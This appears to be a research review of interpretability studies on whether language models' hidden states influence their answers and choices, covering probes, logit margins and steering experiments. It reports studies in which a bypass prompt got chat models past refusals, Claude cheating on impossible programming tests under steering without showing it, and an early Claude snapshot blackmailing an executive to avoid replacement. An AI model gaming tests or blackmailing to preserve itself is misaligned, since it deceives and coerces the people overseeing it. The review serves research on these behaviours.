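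The two inputs in this example are guesses, because the paper doesn't report how well the models' numbers agree with their comparisons. That figure would allow a better test, the partial correlation, which measures the agreement that remains after accounting for the numbers:

(r_rc − r_rn · r_nc) / √((1 − r_rn²)(1 − r_nc²))

In the subscripts, r stands for readout, n for the number given and c for the comparison score. With the figures above, an r_rc of 0.72 gives a partial correlation of zero, while 0.80 would give about 0.31. A clearly positive value would mean that the hidden states predict the comparisons beyond what the model's own numbers do. A value of zero would be inconclusive, since a model might use an estimate in its comparisons and also report it faithfully. The result also depends on which items went into the correlation, and Shrivastava and Holtzman do not specify whether they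 used only held-out ones. A probe's readout for an item in its training set can be close to a copy of the number given.

Shrivastava and Holtzman argue that the model uses its estimates, since both tasks force it to assess the attribute. To say which of two occupations has the higher average IQ, the model must make some assessment of IQ, and it plausibly makes the same one when it gives a number. However, the readouts come from a sentence that does not mention IQ, while the comparison prompt asks about IQ before it names the occupations. The model can therefore already be working on IQ when it reaches "roofers". It may then use an estimate that the word always triggers, or it may work one out because of the question. Both possibilities predict the correlations that Shrivastava and Holtzman found, but only an estimate that the word always triggers could influence advice to a roofer who never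 mentioned intelligence.

Swapping the order would help to separate them. If the occupations come first and the question last, the hidden states at the occupations' names cannot depend on the question. A researcher could swap those states between two occupations and see whether the model's choice changes with them, though this would also swap everything else the states encode about the occupations.

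The comparisons are also weak evidence of how the assistant behaves in normal use, because Shrivastava and Holtzman used a bypass prompt for these questions too, so they measured a model that had already stopped refusing. They write that chat models typically refuse such comparisons, but they did not measure how often, because running 15,000 more prompts for each attribute and model would have taken too much computing. A random sample of 500 pairs would have given the refusal rate to within about 4 percentage points. Without that rate, we can't tell whether a comparison reveals information the model would have withheld or given anyway. For percentage of women, it is more likely that the model would have given it, since gemma-2-9b-it stated the figure itself 90% of the time. Occupation IQ, which it refused to estimate 80% of the time, is a better example of refused information influencing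 judgements, but it is only one attribute in one model.

The researchers also did not intervene on the hidden states. They say they were interested in whether the information is accessible, not in whether one can manipulate it. Steering would not be difficult here, and the percentage of women could serve as a control, because a push along the IQ direction should leave the model's answers about women mostly unchanged. If both sets of answers changed, the push would probably be disturbing the model more generally. No one appears to have published this experiment for IQ estimates or replicated the original comparisons. The career-advice example also has not been tested.

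### Comparisons without a bypass prompt

Other researchers have since asked chat models for similar comparisons without using a bypass prompt. In *The silicon gaze*, which appeared in January 2026, Kerche, Zook and Graham asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 20.3 million questions. The questions covered 311 kinds of comparison between countries, states, cities or neighbourhoods, including which of two countries has smarter people. The prompt told the model to choose one place and return only its name. In pilot tests, GPT-4o-mini's answers differed from those of the larger GPT-4o in under 3% of cases.

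In Axios' *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Antonio* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson objected that forced choices and older models do not reflect typical use or current behaviour. The objection to forced choices applies even more to Shrivastava and Holtzman, who first had to overcome refusals. A model asked an open question may decline to rank anyone, and an instruction to return a single name removes that option. Kerche and colleagues acknowledge that their format suppresses ambiguity and nuance.

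Free text avoids the problem but is harder to score. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which the prompt told models to avoid a concept. The models almost entirely stopped mentioning it, yet their text remained closer in meaning to the concept than text they wrote when the prompt did not contain it. The concept therefore influenced ordinary writing, with no bypass or forced choice. But the prompt named the concept in order to prohibit it, and naming it may be enough to pull the text toward it. A refused IQ estimate comes from training and is not mentioned in the prompt, so the result does not carry over directly.

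A smaller test raises doubts about what forced comparisons measure. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Never tell an AI you're from Naples*, asked four open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 3, in which of two European cities people were more intelligent. According to Kayser-Bril, current models refuse to say where people are most intelligent when asked directly but will compare two cities, although the article gives no refusal rates. All four models ranked Stockholm and Vienna at or near the top and Naples, Marseille and Sofia at the bottom. Kayser-Bril asked about each pair twice and counted only matching answers, so the rankings are not simply noise.

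Kayser-Bril also asked for the most stupid cities. A model with a consistent estimate of intelligence should reverse its ranking, but only Gemma 3's two lists were negatively correlated. Two of the others seemed to put Vienna or Stockholm first in almost any category. All four models also supplied a ranking for an adjective that Kayser-Bril had made up. For some models, a ranking by "intelligence" may therefore be little more than a ranking by general esteem. A probe for IQ could still agree with it, because esteem and IQ estimates are correlated.

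Shrivastava and Holtzman's results are some evidence against this explanation. Esteem might explain the ranking of occupations by IQ, but a ranking by esteem probably wouldn't also match the percentage of women. A stricter check would be to correlate the IQ readouts with the comparisons on each of the other eleven occupation questions. If the readouts predicted comparisons of income or job satisfaction as well as they predict comparisons of IQ, the probe would have found something broader than an IQ estimate. The readouts and comparison scores already exist, so this check would not require running the models again.

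## A correct verdict that never reaches the answer

Logic problems have exact solutions, so it is easier to tell whether a model's estimate was lost before it answered than it is with the IQ of roofers, for which there is no agreed figure. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave 600 sets of premises in plain English to Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model with 0.6 billion parameters. They presented each set twice, once with a conclusion that follows from it and once with a conclusion that does not. The invalid conclusion differed from the valid one by a single change, usually an added or removed negation. They asked the model whether the conclusion follows and allowed only a one-word answer, YES or NO.

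The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so it scored exactly 50%. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions that the researchers generated with fixed rules.

A linear probe on the model's hidden states did far better. The problems use 30 logical structures. Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 of them, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The probe's AUC was 0.964, which means that a randomly chosen valid conclusion had a 96.4% chance of getting a higher readout than a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing would give 50%. AUC depends only on the order of the readouts, so it doesn't require a cut-off between valid and invalid.

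Logic explains only part of this result. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, presumably because many of the invalid conclusions sound implausible by themselves. The premises mattered most when the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped. In those cases, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The model therefore computed something from the premises, though less than the overall figure suggests.

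### The score behind the answer

In its last step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. Under greedy decoding, the token with the highest score becomes the output. The logit margin is the difference between two of these scores:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

If YES and NO are the only possible answers, the probability of YES is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the model answers YES whenever m is above zero.

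Villuri and colleagues found that the margin ranked valid above invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, without any probe or training. But all 1,200 margins were positive. Their average lay 4.6 standard deviations above zero, a distance the researchers call the threshold offset. Six invented margins show the effect:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
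| Valid | 3.9 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 3.4 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 3.0 | YES (wrong) | YES (wrong) |
| Valid | 2.8 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 2.5 | YES (wrong) | NO |
| Invalid | 2.1 | YES (wrong) | NO |

The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.89. With the threshold at zero, three of the six answers are right. Moving it to 2.7 makes five right without changing any margin. No threshold makes all six right, because one invalid conclusion scores above a valid one.

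On the real margins, the researchers fitted the threshold on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, as they had done with the probe. The fitted value was about 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. A margin of 2.93 corresponds to a 95% probability of YES, so under the new rule anything less certain counts as a NO. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, but this requires knowing that half of the conclusions are valid. There was little left to gain, since an AUC of 0.887 allows an accuracy of at most about 80% if the margins of valid and invalid conclusions form two bell curves of equal width.

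This repair changes how the researchers convert scores into answers, without changing the model. Putting four worked examples in the prompt changed the model's own answers and had nearly the same result. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, accuracy rose to 82%, and the AUC barely changed.

Even with the threshold at zero, the verdict had some effect on the model's output probabilities. In the invented example, margins of 3.4 and 2.5 give NO probabilities of 3.2% and 7.6%. Greedy decoding gives the same answer in both cases, but a model that samples its answers would answer NO more than twice as often to the second conclusion as to the first.

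### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers carry no information about the truth, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible causes by comparing the AUC of the margin with that of a probe:

| Diagnosis | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A different threshold, or a prompt that shifts the margins |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Only a method with access to the hidden states |
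| Absent | Low | Low | Nothing, since there is no verdict to recover |

Information is "concealed" if it lies along directions in the hidden states that barely affect the scores for YES and NO. The term doesn't imply intent. The researchers give no cut-offs for "high" and "low", and more than one cause can apply to the same model. Qwen3-0.6B is mainly miscalibrated on the logic problems, but its probe still beats its margin by 0.076, and the information behind that gap is concealed.

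To test whether the comparison can also find no information, the researchers built a second task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a statement about where it ends up. Each false position was the true end of another path with the same number of moves, so the model could not judge the statement from the position alone. The model again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, and the researchers diagnosed the information as absent. This is the least secure of the three diagnoses, because a linear probe can miss information that a model stores in another form.

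For paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Villuri and colleagues describe this as a smaller version of the logic result, but by their own criteria it is closer to concealment. The margin beat guessing by less than half as much as the probe did, and by the bell-curve calculation, moving the threshold would give an accuracy of about 56% at best.

Something similar happens with real software. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, showed five open models Python functions with a known security flaw and, separately, the repaired versions. A model's written verdict was the same for both versions in 72% to 97% of cases. The margin ranked the flawed function higher in only 34% to 58% of cases, depending on the model and prompt, so a new threshold would not have helped much. A probe trained on other types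 of flaw ranked the flawed function higher in 61% to 67% of cases. That is better than chance for every model, but it is weak evidence that the models know about the flaw.

One of Villuri and colleagues' results fits none of the three diagnoses. When the prompt asked for "B" if the conclusion was supported and "A" if it was not, the margins of the larger model, Qwen3-4B, had an AUC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options, which means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed. Moving the threshold left accuracy at about 50%, but swapping the two letters would have fixed almost all of the problem.

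### Larger models

The all-YES behaviour disappeared in larger models, and so did most of the probe's advantage:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, only YES or NO allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

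The 8B model did worse in free text because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Its probe's advantage of 0.008 (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.019) is barely distinguishable from zero.

Even when the gap in AUC is small, a probe can correct many of the model's errors. The probe was right on 52 of the 82 problems that the 4B model got wrong. But it must also have been wrong on about 30 that the model got right, since its overall accuracy was 95.0% and the model's was 93.2%.

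The offset was present before post-training. The base version of the 0.6B model already answered YES almost every time, with margins averaging 2.6 standard deviations above zero, while the base 4B model's margins were well centred. The failure to give the correct verdict as the answer therefore has a different origin from a refusal, which a model learns mostly in post-training.

### Hidden factual knowledge

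Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier studies call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. Their argument is convincing for their logic problems, but it does not account for one of the main studies they cite.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put about 1,700 factual questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it had not come up. They then scored every answer in several ways and calculated

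K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

K resembles an AUC computed within a single question. Three of the scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of judging the answer correct when asked. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the hidden states.

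For example, Gemma-2-9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. The correct answer scored higher in three pairs when answers were scored by the model's probability of writing them, in five when scored by the model's own judgement of correctness, and in all eight when scored by the probe.

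On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based score. This is a relative gap, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

A threshold offset cannot explain these figures, because adding a constant to every logit margin does not change how the answers rank, so K stays the same. The judgement of correctness compares the scores of two tokens, "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, so it ranks answers exactly as the logit margin does. The gap that Gekhman and colleagues found is therefore between the margin and the probe, which Villuri and colleagues call a concealed gap. On the logic problems, the concealed gap was about 9% in relative terms for the smallest model and under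 1% for the largest.

Some of the difference may come from the letters. Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letters could reverse a good margin, and Gekhman and colleagues used "A" and "B" in one fixed order. If the letters distorted the models' judgements, K for the output would be too low and the gap too large. Repeating the measurement with YES and NO would settle this. The probe also had the advantage of training on labelled answers to 2,000 other questions, while the output scores involved no training.

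The subject of the question may also matter. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether a model has information about its own correctness that an outside model lacks, by comparing probes on the model's own hidden states with probes on another model's. It reports an advantage for the model's own hidden states on factual questions but not on mathematical reasoning.

Villuri and colleagues used exact labels and one-word answers, so they can show where the verdict gets lost, but only for artificial problems and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Gekhman and colleagues show that hidden states can rank answers to ordinary factual questions better than the output scores do. They cannot say where the information gets lost, and they used only one wording per question, so another prompt might have led the model to state it. Neither group altered hidden states to test what effect the information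 has.

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. They then shifted the model's hidden states so that the second probe's output matched the first's. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.5%. Shifting hidden states along the directions that predict the model's choice can therefore change that choice. But the intervention relied on a probe trained to predict the right answer, so the experiment does not show that the model would use that information unaided.

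An offset could also account for part of the gap Park and colleagues found. On questions about social stereotypes, "undetermined" was the right option about half the time. Llama chose it in only 13% to 27% of cases, and the probe in 38% to 51%. With three options, a misplaced threshold shows up as a bias against one of them. The researchers did not test how much of the gap a simple correction for this bias would close.

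### The same information under another question

Villuri and colleagues also asked Qwen3-0.6B the negated question, to which the correct answer was NO for valid conclusions and YES for invalid ones. The model still answered YES in most cases, and 32 of its 40 NOs fell on invalid conclusions. Its accuracy dropped to 38%, below chance. (These figures fit a run of 200 problems, half with valid conclusions, in which 68 YESes and 8 NOs were correct.) If the NOs had fallen at random, 32 or more of the 40 would land on invalid conclusions about once in 11,000 tries.

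So the information that made no difference to the answers under the original question apparently affected them under the negated one, and it made them worse. A model can be influenced by the falsehood of a sentence without applying it correctly to the question. Nobody repeated this test without the premises, so the NOs may also reflect how implausible a conclusion sounded rather than whether it followed.

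Rewording can have this effect because it moves the margins. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order, accuracy fell as the threshold offset grew (Spearman correlation −0.93). Once the offset passed about two standard deviations, the answers were no better than guessing. The AUC of each model's margins varied much less than its accuracy. The offset can also go the other way. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that five larger models leaned toward "no" when asked about English legal texts. Four of them did so even when asked whether they disagreed, which reversed the meaning of "no".

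Factual recall also depends on the question, though not on every change of wording. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that rephrasing a question had no significant effect in 13 models, but reversing it to ask for the other half of the fact made it harder to answer. Among facts that GPT-5 could complete in their original context, it answered 82.9% of the forward questions and 74% of the reversed ones. When the models could choose from a list, reversed questions were no harder. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals.

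Such a context can be very small. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) supplied only the first token of the right answer and corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors made by 16 open models, although that token gives away part of the answer. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with text that contained no part of the answer, the sentence "Let me think" repeated many times. The model's accuracy on a set of hard factual questions was then 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning.

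Information can also be easy to decode without predicting what the model will do. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong intermediate result in chains of arithmetic. Their probes detected the error with an AUC above 0.98 in every model, but were close to chance at predicting which corrupted chains would end in a wrong answer.

A failure to find influence on one indirect task is therefore weak evidence about another, especially if the researcher looks only at the answers. If a model comparing two occupations always picks the first one listed, asking about each pair in both orders produces only ties, and the Bradley-Terry scores are all equal. The margins may still contain a preference. If the pull toward the first position is 3 and the preference for lawyers over roofers is 0.4, the margin for the first option is 3.4 when lawyers come first and 2.6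 when roofers do. Half the difference between these margins is 0.4, which is the preference for lawyers. That preference could decide the answer under any prompt that weakens the pull toward the first position.

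## Preferences between tasks

Researchers who study which tasks a model prefers have both read and altered hidden states, whereas Shrivastava and Holtzman only read them. These researchers look for a direction in the hidden states that predicts the model's choices, then shift the hidden states along it. A preference here is a tendency to pick some options over others, and does not imply that the model feels anything.

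### From choices to utilities

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied two open chat models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. They assembled 6,000 tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They showed a model two tasks at a time and had it choose which one to complete.

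From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, a number that plays the same role as a Bradley-Terry score. They used a Thurstone model, which treats a task's appeal in any one comparison as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ (the utility) and standard deviation σ. Then

P(i chosen over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If both standard deviations are 1 and the utilities are one unit apart, the model should choose the task with the higher utility 76% of the time.

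A ridge probe then learned to predict the utilities from hidden states. Each hidden state came from the marker that ends the user's message, in a prompt that contained a single task. The prompt did not ask for a comparison, so any information the probe found about the utilities had arisen without one.

Gilg and colleagues fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks, chose the ridge penalty on another 1,000 and kept 1,000 for testing. (An appendix gives the size of the held-out pool as 4,000 tasks.) The utilities for testing came from a separate run of comparisons. For a harder test, they sorted the tasks into 14 topics, such as coding and fiction, and predicted the utilities in each topic with a probe trained on the other 13.

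| Pearson correlation between readouts and utilities | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Unseen topics | 0.834 | 0.872 |

On held-out tasks, the probe accounts for 75% of the variance in Gemma's utilities and 89% in Qwen's.

A probe could predict the utilities just by recognising what a task is about, since harmful requests, for example, rank near the bottom. To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a separate model that turns a text into a list of numbers and had no part in the choices. Probes trained on the chat models' own hidden states predicted the utilities better, and by a wider margin on unseen topics, although the paper shows the size of the margin only in a chart.

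This baseline is much harder to beat than a classifier that counts words, but it isn't conclusive, because a chat model with 27 or 122 billion parameters may simply describe a task in more detail than an encoder with 8 billion. Keeping the task fixed and changing the preference gives better evidence.

### Changing the preference but not the task

When Gilg and colleagues added an instruction such as "you adore cheese" or its opposite, the readouts for tasks about cheese changed along with the model's choices, with a correlation of about 0.95. In a stricter version, they gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about the character's interests. The task that matched the new interest came first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

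These prompts state the preference outright, so a direction that represents whether something is described favourably would also pass the test. The direction seems to represent more than a liking for tasks, since it also separated true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen.

The researchers also prompted the models to play personas, including an evil character who enjoys cruelty. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless rewrites on the same topics, supplied a reply that fulfilled each request, and recorded Gemma's readout at the end of the reply. Without a persona, the harmful versions scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones. With the evil persona, they scored 1.15 higher. The text encoder's scores for the harmful versions were lower in both cases, by 3.23 without a persona and 1.01 with the evil one.

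The evil persona reversed the difference only in some cases. In Qwen, it shrank the difference without reversing it, and the same happened in Gemma when the readout came from the end of the request instead of the reply.

A probe trained without any persona partly carried over to the personas. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the default assistant's, but 0.243 with the predictions of the assistant's probe. Those predictions therefore didn't just reflect the assistant's preferences, though a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only 6% of the variance. In tests among the six personas, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the utilities of the persona it was applied to and 0.67 with those of the persona it was trained on. When a sadistic character was trained into Qwen instead of described in a prompt, almost no transfer remained, with correlations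 of −0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. A readout can therefore mislead anyone who doesn't know which character the model is playing.

### From prediction to control

In the steering test, Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma two tasks, added the probe's direction to the hidden states at one task's tokens (the steered task) and subtracted it at the other's. They expressed the strength c as a fraction of the average length of a hidden state at that layer. Gemma chose the steered task about 1% of the time at c = −0.06 and about 99% of the time at c = +0.06. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The result held for pairs of harmful tasks, pairs of harmless tasks and mixed pairs.

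The test used 150 pairs, each presented in both orders. The researchers used 50 other pairs to choose the layer, but 38 of the 150 test pairs contained a task that also appeared in those 50. They chose the range of c after seeing the results. These choices were therefore not independent of the data, but neither could plausibly produce a swing from 1% to 99%.

Part of the swing comes from steering the two tasks in opposite directions. Steering only one task had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, negative steering could stop the model from choosing a task, but positive steering barely made the model more likely to choose it. The researchers suggest that the model already valued most harmless tasks highly, which left little room for an increase.

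By contrast, ablating the direction from every token left 98% to 99% of Gemma's choices unchanged, even at the layer where steering worked best. Ablating a random direction left only 75% to 96% unchanged. The model can therefore choose without the direction, even though steering with it is enough to control the choice.

One explanation is that the model holds the same information along other directions, as in Jiang's experiments. When the researchers removed the probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe predicted held-out tasks almost as well as before. But it no longer worked on unseen topics, so the remaining directions seem to hold information about particular kinds of task. Removing many directions at once would better test whether the choices depend on any of this information.

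Steering also failed on Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs, the largest swing at the usual strengths was 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma, although Qwen's utilities were easier to predict. Much stronger steering raised it to 0.17 at most. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it processes each token with only some of its parts, and the researchers suspect that steering a single layer works less well on such models. Only the Gemma results therefore show that task preferences can be controlled as well as predicted.

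### Why the best layers differ

Steering Gemma worked between layers 17 and 26 and best at layer 23, while the probe predicted utilities best at layer 32. A further experiment helps to explain this gap. Gilg and colleagues ran the same pair of tasks in both orders and copied the hidden state at the end of the user's message from one run into the other. Copying it at layers up to 24 almost never changed the choice. Copying it at layers 28 to 34 reversed more than half of the choices, and from layer 35 on it again had almost no effect.

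Gemma probably evaluates each task at the task's own tokens, gathers the result at the end of the message, and has used it by layer 35. The probe at layer 32 reads the result of that earlier evaluation, so pushing on the task tokens at that layer comes too late.

Some of the information Gemma gathers must be about position ("choose the second one") rather than about the task itself, because about 31% of choices still flipped when the researchers copied the hidden state into a prompt with two unrelated tasks. When the tasks were the same, about 84% flipped.

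After layer 35, changing preferences at the end of the message no longer affects the choice, but a probe can still detect them well past that layer. A researcher who steered only at the layer where the probe works best, or later, could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information. The choice of layer therefore matters, as does the choice of direction, which Sadeghi and Becker examined.

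### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gilg and colleagues started from choices and looked for a direction that predicts them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic instead examined whether the directions for emotion words affect choices. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model at the time.

The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "blissful", "hostile" and "desperate". A character in each story felt the emotion, but the model was not allowed to name it. The researchers fed the stories back through the model and averaged its hidden states from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They subtracted the average over all emotions from the average for each one, then removed the main directions along which the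 hidden states vary in emotionally neutral dialogues. This left one "emotion vector" per word.

The researchers wrote 64 activities and asked the model which of two it would prefer, covering all 4,032 ordered pairs. They compared the logits for "A" and "B" instead of waiting for a written answer. They used the results to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess, which is a Bradley-Terry score in other units. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of being preferred. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

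Next, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly its hidden states at the activity's tokens pointed along each emotion vector. Strength along the "blissful" vector had a correlation of 0.71 with the Elo scores, and strength along the "hostile" vector had a correlation of −0.74. These are among the strongest of 171 correlations, but with 64 activities, the best of 171 unrelated vectors would reach only about 0.35. A more serious problem is that the question about feelings comes before the activity in the prompt, so the emotion may be a response to the question. Gilg and colleagues avoided this by showing the model only the task.

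In a steering test, Sofroniew and colleagues divided the activities into two halves and added an emotion vector at the tokens of one half while the model chose between activities. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 Elo points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if a choice had been even, the model would now choose the steered activity 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% of the time with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the size and sign of the effect closely matched the earlier correlations (r = 0.85). Positive emotions raised the scores, so the results can't be explained by large added vectors simply making any activity less attractive.

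The pushes were large, though. They had a strength of 0.5 relative to the average length of a hidden state and were applied across several layers, whereas Gilg and colleagues' test used at most 0.06 at one layer. The result shows that emotion vectors can shift preferences, but it is weaker evidence of how much they do so at ordinary levels.

### Cheating with no sign of desperation

The same study contains a clearer case of unstated influence. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases. Steering along the "desperate" direction raised the cheating rate from about 5% at a strength of −0.1 to about 70% at +0.1.

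In one task, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than was possible. It cheated in 30% of runs without steering, and in every run when steered toward "desperate" at a strength of only 0.05. The published transcript of a steered run shows no clear sign of desperation or any other emotion. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the reasoning as composed and methodical. Steering away from "calm" also increased cheating but left obvious traces, such as outbursts in capital letters.

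The study found behaviour driven by an emotion vector with no sign of emotion in the text. The evidence is an example rather than a count, and the researchers note that visible signs generally became more common with stronger steering. The model's written reasoning openly described the shortcut, including the formula it planned to use and why it would pass the tests, but it did not mention the influence of the emotion vector, which made this plan more likely.

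The researchers steered the model in this experiment, so the result shows that such an influence can act without leaving a trace, but not how often this happens. In a transcript without steering, activity along the "desperate" direction rose as the model's attempts failed and fell after the shortcut passed the tests. That fits the same explanation but is only a correlation.

### What open models reproduce

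Anthropic did not release its code, and outsiders cannot inspect Claude's hidden states, so reproductions have to use other models. Several have found a similar arrangement of emotion vectors. In Claude, the direction along which the 171 vectors differ most correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is). *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 in the base model Gemma-2-27B. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports peaks of 0.76 and 0.83 in two small chat models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

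These results provide little evidence about influence, because neither study tested whether the vectors change preferences. The arrangement is also unsurprising, since Sofroniew and colleagues expected a simple text encoder to produce a similar one from the same stories.

In the most direct check, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (Hong, 2026) repeated the preference experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. The correlations were nearly the same as in Claude, at 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile", but the steering effects differed. Steering with "content" lowered the average Elo score by 4.6 points, and steering with "hostile" raised it by 0.7. Only 3 of 35 vectors moved the scores in the expected direction.

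Hong still sees strong evidence of causation, because the size of the shifts had an almost perfect negative correlation with the earlier correlations (r = −0.962). The proposed explanation is that positive emotions raised the scores of helpful activities but lowered those of harmful ones even more. If so, the vectors strengthened the model's existing preferences instead of making every activity they were applied to more attractive, and this effect differs from the one in Claude.

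The effect is also very small, since a shift of 4.6 Elo points changes a task's chance of being chosen from 50% to 49.3%. Hong attributes this to Llama's narrower range of Elo scores, but Claude's range was only 3.6 times as wide, while its shift for the positive emotion was 46 times as large. Hong steered at one layer instead of several, which may explain more of the difference. An earlier run with fewer emotions and stories moved the scores in the expected direction for all ten vectors tested, so the direction of the effect may depend on details of the method.

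*Gemotions*, a reproduction with the larger Gemma-4-31B, tested blackmail instead of preferences. In Anthropic's version, an early snapshot of Claude could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and steering with the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%. *Gemotions* reports a rise from 86% to 89%, with 100 trials in each condition, which is well within chance. So the link between emotion vectors and preferences recurs in open models, but it is not yet clear that the vectors also control behaviour there.

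### The same words with different hidden states

In most steering experiments, steering also changes what the model writes, and the model then reads its own words. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, separated the effect of steering from the effect of the text. They first had an unsteered model write short descriptions of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then fed the finished text back in and steered the model toward pleasant or unpleasant states only at the tokens describing visits to one zone. Finally, they switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

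The text was identical in every condition, and only the key-value cache differed. This cache holds numbers that a model computes from its hidden states and uses when processing later tokens. In five of seven open models, a more positive push made the model favour that zone more. The effect was not robust in Qwen3-32B or in Gemma-3-27B, the model whose choices Gilg and colleagues easily controlled with another vector.

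Several checks support the result. The effect reversed in all five models when they were asked which zone to avoid, whereas most of the city rankings in Kayser-Bril's test did not reverse. Directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow had smaller effects. Most models could still repeat the descriptions word for word, so steering had not simply garbled their content.

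The stored information seems to be about the zone, not the model. In tests on three models, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits so that a woman named Maya made them. Steering her visits moved the models' choices about as much as steering their own visits did, with ratios between the two effects of 0.99 to 1.08.

They also traced the effect through the training of OLMo-2-32B, whose developers have published its intermediate versions. The base model's choices barely depended on the hidden push. The effect appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation, a stage of post-training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The valence direction hardly changed between versions. The model therefore seems to acquire the information in pretraining and learn to act on it in post-training.

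### How far the preferences are unstated

None of these studies found a model concealing a preference. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model what it would prefer and call the results self-reported preferences. In Gilg and colleagues' experiment, the model showed its preference by choosing a task. The strength and cause of the preference went unstated, mostly because nobody asked the model about them.

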